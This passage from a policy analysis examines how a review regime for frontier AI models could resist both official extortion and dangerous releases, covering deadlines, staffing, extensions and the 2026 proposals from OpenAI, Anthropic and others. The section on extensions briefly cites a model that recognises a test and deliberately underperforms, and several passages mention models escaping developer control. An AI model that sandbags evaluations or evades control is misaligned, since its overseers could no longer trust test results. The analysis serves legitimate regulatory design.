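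The drug evidence is more useful for planning the last weeks of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines began. An AI reviewer with 30 days could finish its main tests by day 20 and use the last ten to get outside advice, work through disagreements among staff and word any conditions. It could also avoid setting deadlines in the last week of the year.

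The reviewer's income should not depend on meeting its deadlines. Staff who could lose their funding for lateness will be tempted to approve, because a late decision is obvious at once and a bad one may take years to discover. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, notes that the agency negotiates its fees with industry and reports to the companies on whether it met its deadlines. The institute warns that this gives the companies leverage.

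### How many models staff can review at once

The deadline also has to match the number of staff. The average number of models under review is the number submitted per day multiplied by the length of a review in days. With 40 submissions a year, a 30-day review means about 3.3 models under review at once, and a 90-day review about 9.9. If the staff can handle only four at once, they can keep up with 30-day reviews on average, but not with 90-day reviews.

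| | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Average number under review if none has to wait | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Reviews the staff can finish in a year | 49 | 16 |
| Growth of the queue in a year | None on average | 24 |

If every model got a full 90-day review, a developer that submitted a model at the end of the first year would wait almost 18 months for its review to start. The reviewer could meet the 90-day deadline by spreading its staff over all the models, but each would then get only as much work as a full team does in about 37 days. That is only slightly more work than in a 30-day review, and the developer would wait three times as long. A longer deadline improves safety only if the reviewer also gets more staff, or if a particular test needs time more than labour.

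Even the 30-day review would sometimes run late. If developers submitted models at random times, five or more would need review at once almost a quarter of the time. Someone would then have to decide whose model waited, and that person could sell a place at the front of the queue. The reviewer should take models in the order developers completed their files, and publish any exception with the reasons for it.

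Shorter reviews for simpler cases would free staff for the others. If half of the 40 models needed only a seven-day check, the reviewer could spend 60 days on each of the rest and still average about 3.7 models under review at a time. This would leave little spare capacity, so the reviewer would need outside laboratories on call for busy months. A second team should recheck some of the models that got the short review, because a captured reviewer could use it to approve a dangerous model.

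A government can also slow a reviewer by cutting its staff. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six, and the medical article *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* predicted that drug reviews would take longer as a result. Similar cuts at an AI reviewer would delay launches if the rule forbade release when the deadline passed without a decision, and would put untested models on sale if the rule permitted it.

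### How each side plays for time

An official can keep the review period from starting by declaring Alder's file incomplete, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The law could require a published checklist and give the reviewer three working days to list everything missing. After that, the file would count as complete.

An official can stop the clock by asking for information. If each request stops a 30-day clock for ten days, three requests double the length of the review. A request should stop the clock only when the reviewer cannot finish a named test without the answer, and the clock should restart when Alder replies. The reviewer should continue its other tests while it waits. The reviewer could make one such request without permission but would need the review court's approval for another. If Alder sent a useless answer, the court could keep the clock stopped, so Alder would gain nothing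 by being evasive.

Developers can also exploit the deadline, especially if they may release a model when the reviewer hasn't answered in time. Alder could submit its model just before a holiday, submit eight versions at once, or replace the model on day 25 with one that has had more training. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that drug companies timed their applications to get a hurried December review, but a drug company cannot start selling a drug just because the FDA misses its deadline.

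The reviewer could require a month's notice of each submission, count only working days toward the deadline, and take one model at a time from each developer when others are waiting. Replacing the model with a substantially different one should restart the review period. Small developers may struggle to predict launch dates a month ahead, so they should be able to move a booked date once without losing their place.

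A rival's best moment to object is the last day, when the reviewer has no time to check the claim and may be afraid to ignore it. Drug companies used citizen petitions in much the same way. The reviewer could set day 20 as the last day for ordinary objections. It should still read later warnings, but move the deadline only if one justifies an emergency extension. If Birch doesn't learn about Alder's model until the launch, its warning should go through the procedure for models already on sale.

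### Small changes and staged release

Developers update their models often, so the law has to define which changes need a new review. If every change counted, an official could restart the review period over a corrected spelling mistake. But a developer could get a less capable version approved and then improve it in small steps if the law covered only new models. A fair rule would require another review after substantial new training, weaker safeguards or access to new tools, and would compare the model with the last version that had a full review.

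A developer that repairs a fault should not have to restart the whole review. Within ten days, the reviewer could repeat the failed test and, because a repair sometimes breaks something else, a sample of the others. But the reviewer must not let a developer keep resubmitting a model until it passes by chance. If a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, five attempts with only trivial changes between them give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. The developer should have to explain what it changed and why that should help, and the reviewer should combine the new results with the old ones if the change made no real difference.

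Staged release can give the reviewer more evidence without keeping the model off the market. Alder might start with vetted customers, then open its service to the public, and publish the weights last, if at all. Each stage needs its own deadline and default rule, or the first stage becomes another open-ended review.

Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators re-examine some of the drugs approved in busy periods before they go on sale. An AI reviewer could re-examine a model while vetted customers used it. The reviewer should choose these models by lot from those approved in a busy month or just before a deadline, so that an official could not single out Alder's.

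### Extensions for new evidence

Sometimes a reviewer finds a serious problem on day 28 and cannot investigate it by day 30. It should then be able to extend the review by up to 14 days, on four conditions:

- It has new evidence of a specific danger in this model, which it could not reasonably have found earlier.
- It names the test that would settle the question and the number of days the test needs.
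- It gives the evidence to the developer and the review court on the day it extends the review.
- The extension ends automatically, and only a judge can grant another.

Neither a staff shortage nor the general worry that models can hide their abilities during tests would qualify. Signs that Alder's model had recognised a particular test and deliberately done badly on it would qualify, because the reviewer could no longer rely on the result. A rival's late warning would qualify only after the reviewer had reproduced the danger.

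If the extension ends without a decision, the ordinary default should apply, with restricted release and a hearing. If the new test has confirmed a serious danger by then, the reviewer should refuse the model and give its reasons. If the test is still running, the judge can keep Alder's model off the market a little longer, but the reviewer has to show what it did with the first 14 days.

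## Test whole proposals against both threats

A strict deadline does little to help a developer if the official who misses it can shut the model down under another law. A designer therefore has to judge a proposal as a whole, checking whether it would stop officials from selling decisions and whether it would block a dangerous model that someone powerful wants released. The most detailed American proposals of 2026 come from AI companies and people close to them, who know the technology well but also have something to gain.

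### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would make the launch decision, publish the findings and explain its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, and the new law would override state laws on the same risks.

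These terms suit OpenAI because the reviewer could never block its launches. They also benefit everyone else, because a reviewer without a veto has little to offer in exchange for favors.

Khan (2026) reviews this blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan's main objection is that the evaluation binds developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, because if CAISI is slow, models launch without review. This weakness is serious given CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws at once, while the methods for measuring loss of control might take years to develop. In the meantime, neither the state nor the federal rules would work.

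OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that lack a recognised safety evaluation. If only CAISI's evaluations counted, an official could keep the developer out of government contracts by letting the deadline pass, though the developer could still sell to everyone else.

### Anthropic's three positions

Anthropic has described the power to block models in three different ways since June. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen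 the other three.

A government agency could then fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But it could act only if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

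Anthropic lists further protections legislators could add, such as requiring the agency to go to court, holding equally capable models to the same standard, and giving developers fast judicial review.

This would make extortion hard, because an official could not invent a danger that no evaluator had found. But the agency would also be unable to act on a danger that the evaluator missed. The framework also does not clearly require an evaluation before each launch. Developers would publish test results when they deployed a model and a broader risk report every six months, which could be too late for a model whose weights are already public.

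In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the judge would sit in Washington.

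*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why safety campaigners were angry. The judge need not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

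Accounts differ on whether the draft would stop officials from bypassing the court. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that it does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the draft would make the lawful route slow and difficult while leaving open the route officials used in June. An honest official with an urgent worry would then have the same reason to avoid the court as a dishonest one.

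Mowshowitz would reverse the order and have the government take a dangerous model down first, then argue the case in court soon afterwards. That is safer when the harm may be irreversible, but it gives officials a few days' leverage over any developer they choose. Cimino conceded that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said Anthropic would revise the sections on state law.

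On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under these principles, the government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block a model's release, internal training or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants to limit how fast models improve, possibly by requiring a wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

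The November version is the safest of the three because it covers models that a company uses internally before release. It is also the easiest to abuse, because "unacceptable risk" is much vaguer than the four violations in the June framework, and Amodei would add "other key national security risks" to the list of dangers. Protection against abuse would depend almost entirely on the process, which he does not spell out.

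### Who gains from Anthropic's proposals?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A speed limit might help the leader stay ahead. According to Axios, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

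The charge is plausible but incomplete. The size thresholds spare small newcomers, which a company trying to shut out competition would not want. A power to block the most dangerous models would also be used most often against whichever company had the most capable one. Anthropic also says it has already put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

Anthropic's interest in the October draft was almost the opposite. It had lost two models to a government order and a large customer to the Pentagon dispute. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling in that dispute exposes other businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Hashim thinks the draft is clearly the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Critics can find a selfish motive for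 both the strict plan and the weak one, so legislators will learn more from the plans' wording than from the motives behind them.

### Certifying auditors

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, proposes to regulate companies instead of models. A federal agency or council would certify private auditors to check whether each large laboratory followed its own safety plan and how it governed the use of AI to build better AI. The government could require companies to be certified, or encourage it by buying only from certified companies or reducing their legal liability. Ball discloses that he will next work at OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that supports this kind of auditing.

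Ball has good reasons for not regulating individual models. Laboratories produce many models, the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, and future models may change every day. A continuous audit would also cover the models that companies use internally, and officials could not use it to hold up a launch.

But an official could still threaten to revoke an auditor's certificate, which would put the company's own certification at risk. A developer that lost certification could lose customers and insurance for every product it sells, so this threat might give the official more leverage than threatening to delay one model. It would be slower and more visible to carry out, though, because the official would have to either get the auditor's cooperation or remove the auditor. Ball admits that the audits would at first mostly test laboratories against plans they wrote themselves,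 so a dangerous model could pass if the plan was poor.

### The bills in Congress

The main safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating model development for three years.

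According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators to meet standards and hold licences, but the leaked Anthropic draft does not. The Act overrides state laws on frontier AI, such as California's, but not child safety laws.

The MONITOR Act would give the government stronger powers by requiring approval before release, and the "kill switch" bill would do so for emergencies. Each has a sensible purpose, but Congress could make extortion worse by passing several such bills together. Much like the truck drivers in Aceh, a developer might then have to satisfy one department before launch and another afterwards, while a third kept its export controls.

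### How the proposals compare

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Nobody | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody directly, though a company could lose its certificate |
| Who can dismiss the decider | The president can probably dismiss CAISI's head | Not stated, but probably the president | Nobody can simply dismiss the judge, but the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary | Officials could withdraw an auditor's certificate |
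| Limits on conditions | Strong, as CAISI only recommends | Strong, with four listed violations | Strong, with a very high threshold | None stated |
| Deadline and default | A legal deadline of unstated length, then release | None for a launch | None reported, and release goes ahead unless a judge stops it | None for a launch |
| Treatment of rivals | No rule | Evaluators without a stake, and equal standards | No rule reported | No rule |
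| Appeal | None described | Fast judicial review, as an option | A judge decides from the start | None described |
| Bypass powers | Left in place | Not addressed | Disputed | Not addressed |

None of the four proposals has a procedure for handling a competitor's complaint, and only the leaked draft might restrict the powers that officials used in June. Most of the effort has gone into deciding who may block a model under the new law, which helps little if officials can keep using the powers they already have.

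### A White House wants a favour

Three cases show how two different designs would work. The first design is OpenAI's blueprint, with an assumed deadline of 30 days. The second is a limited veto, which adds a deadline and a court to Anthropic's June framework. Under the limited veto, the reviewer has 30 days and may refuse a model only for failing a published test. If the reviewer reaches no decision, vetted customers get the model on day 30 and a court rules by day 44. Officials who want to use export controls or other laws to keep the model off the American market must go to the same court.

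Suppose that on day 10 of the review a White House aide tells Alder that its chatbot should speak more kindly about the president. The Center for American Progress has warned of secret demands like this.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Commerce Secretary can tell CAISI to work slowly, but Alder can ignore the aide and launch on day 30. That is a much better position than OpenAI had with GPT-5.6. However, the Commerce Secretary also runs export controls, and a letter like the one Anthropic received could take the model off the market within hours. The blueprint has no fast appeal against such a letter. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's exclusion took 200 days. A shutdown that long would cost Alder about $6.6 billion, using the earlier assumption of about $33 million a day in revenue after running costs.

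Under the limited veto, Alder records the call and files the record with the court under seal. The president can dismiss the reviewer's head and appoint someone more obedient. If the new head refuses the model on day 30, a judge rules by day 44, and Alder loses about $460 million. If the new head stalls, Alder loses about $276 million, because vetted customers can buy the model during the delay. Unless a judge extended it, an emergency order would last seven days and cost Alder about $230 million.

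Alder might still give in, because being polite is easy. But the new head would have to sign a refusal that gave false reasons, and a judge would have the record of the call. OpenAI's blueprint better protects a developer from the reviewer, while the limited veto better protects it from everyone else in the government.

### A rival reports a flaw three days after launch

Alder's model is now on sale, and Birch says it has found a way to make the model attack hospital computers.

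| Time since the report | OpenAI's blueprint | Limited veto |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Alder decides whether to block the technique | The reviewer's staff try it on Alder's model, Birch's and others, and ask Alder to block such requests meanwhile |
| Day 2 | CAISI can recommend a repair, with no date by which it must finish testing | If the danger is real and imminent, the reviewer orders every affected developer to block the feature, and tells the court |
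| Day 9 | Alder still decides | The order ends unless a judge has extended it |

If Birch is lying, OpenAI's blueprint does no harm through CAISI, because CAISI cannot stop sales. Under the limited veto, Alder faces a day or two of extra refusals before the reviewer publicly closes the complaint.

If Birch is right, Alder has good reasons to repair the flaw quickly under either design, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The designs differ when Alder denies the problem. CAISI could only repeat its advice, and a worried official would look for another way to act. Birch could also skip CAISI and call a Cabinet member. In June, such a call led to a shutdown within about a day.

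Neither design works well if Alder has published the model's weights. The reviewer's most useful step on day 1 would then be to warn the hospitals.

### A dangerous model from a favoured company

Suppose instead that Alder's chief executive is a friend of the president, and by day 20 the tests show that Alder's new model helps novices grow a pathogen. Nobody at Alder or in the White House wants a delay.

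Under OpenAI's blueprint, nobody can stop the launch on day 30. The Commerce Secretary could prevent CAISI from finishing its report, and Alder could then launch without penalty. If CAISI did finish, Alder would have to publish the findings, and some customers might stay away. The law would also override state rules on the same danger. The only remaining protection would be liability after people have been hurt, which Khan notes the blueprint leaves as a single principle.

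Anthropic's leaked draft would do no better, because only the Commerce Department could go to court, and it would choose not to. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

The limited veto also fails if the reviewer's head approves the model on day 25. An approval gives Alder nothing to appeal, and the court hears a case automatically only when the reviewer misses its deadline. A designer who thought mainly about extortion could easily overlook this gap.

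One fix is to have a failed test, rather than the reviewer's decision, trigger a hearing. An independent laboratory would send its results to the court and the public by day 20. A model that exceeded the published limit would stay off the market until a judge ruled, by day 34 at the latest, even if the reviewer had approved it. A friendly official could then help Alder only by changing the limit for every developer or by corrupting the laboratory.

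The hearing would also need someone to argue against release, because the government would be on Alder's side. Federal courts generally hear only people with a concrete injury, which would exclude most worried researchers. Congress could give the job to state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president and have a better chance of meeting that requirement. If they could act only after a failed test, a state would find it hard to use the power for extortion. Even someone who wants a single national standard therefore has a strong reason not to override state authority completely.

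### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. A spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be a top priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any regulation and thinks a veto-proof bipartisan majority is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of doing nothing and may cooperate.

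A law before 2029 therefore probably needs either many Republican votes or the president's consent. Some kind of law has wider support than one might expect. After the June directive, which it saw as an example of arbitrary power, the Cato Institute (2026) called on Congress to pass a framework, even though it opposes pre-approval of models.

However, the most likely compromise may be a bad one. A president has more reason to accept a new power to block models than a limit on the export controls he already has. To get his signature, negotiators could keep the new power and drop the limit. Such a law might catch more dangerous models, but it would also give officials another approval they could trade for favors. Legislators who care about both threats should refuse to separate the two provisions.

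From January, the new majority's committee chairs can hold hearings, demand the unpublished review framework and ask the Government Accountability Office to examine how long each developer has waited, all without the president's approval.

### Signs of abuse that outsiders could watch for

Journalists, researchers and investors could also watch a review regime for signs of abuse, if the reviewer published its decisions, dates and contact logs.

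| Sign | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One company waits longer | Days from a complete file to a decision, for models of similar ability | Its models are riskier |
| A condition matches no test result | Each condition and the published findings | The relevant finding is classified |
| Officials call before a reversal | Contacts in the two weeks before the head overrules the staff | Hard cases attract both calls and reversals |
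| A model fails a test and gets approval | Failures and approvals, by company | The developer repaired the fault |
| A rival complains just before a launch | The date it found the flaw and the date it reported it | It needed time to confirm the result |
| A company grants a favour near its approval | Settlements, donations and investments in the same month | Large companies make such announcements often |

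The small number of reviews limits what these comparisons can show. Suppose the reviewer handles 40 models a year, eight of them Alder's, and reviews take 20 days on average, give or take about ten. If Alder's reviews average ten days longer than the others, one year of data would make chance an unlikely explanation. If they average five days longer, it would take about two and a half years of data. Someone who checks five developers separately, using the usual statistical standard, will also find one that looks unusual about one year in five, even if the reviewer treats them all alike.

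Tracking contacts before reversals could give an earlier warning. Suppose the reviewer's head overrules the staff in six of 40 cases, and the White House had called about four of those six but only five of the other 34. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than 2 per cent of the time. An inspector general would then know which four files to examine, though the pattern would not prove extortion, because the White House may have good reasons to call about the most dangerous models.

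Lenient treatment of favoured companies is harder to spot than delay. Outsiders could count the serious flaws researchers find in each company's models in the first 90 days after approval. A company whose models pass quickly and then need many urgent repairs may have had an easy review, or it may have more users looking for flaws. Comparing models with similar numbers of users would help distinguish these explanations.

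Most of these records are not yet publicly available. Outsiders can still track the dates of limited previews and full launches, developers' statements about government requests, and the departures of senior testing staff. Once a developer goes public, its filings must also disclose important legal and regulatory risks, which may include a dispute with the reviewer that neither side wants to discuss.
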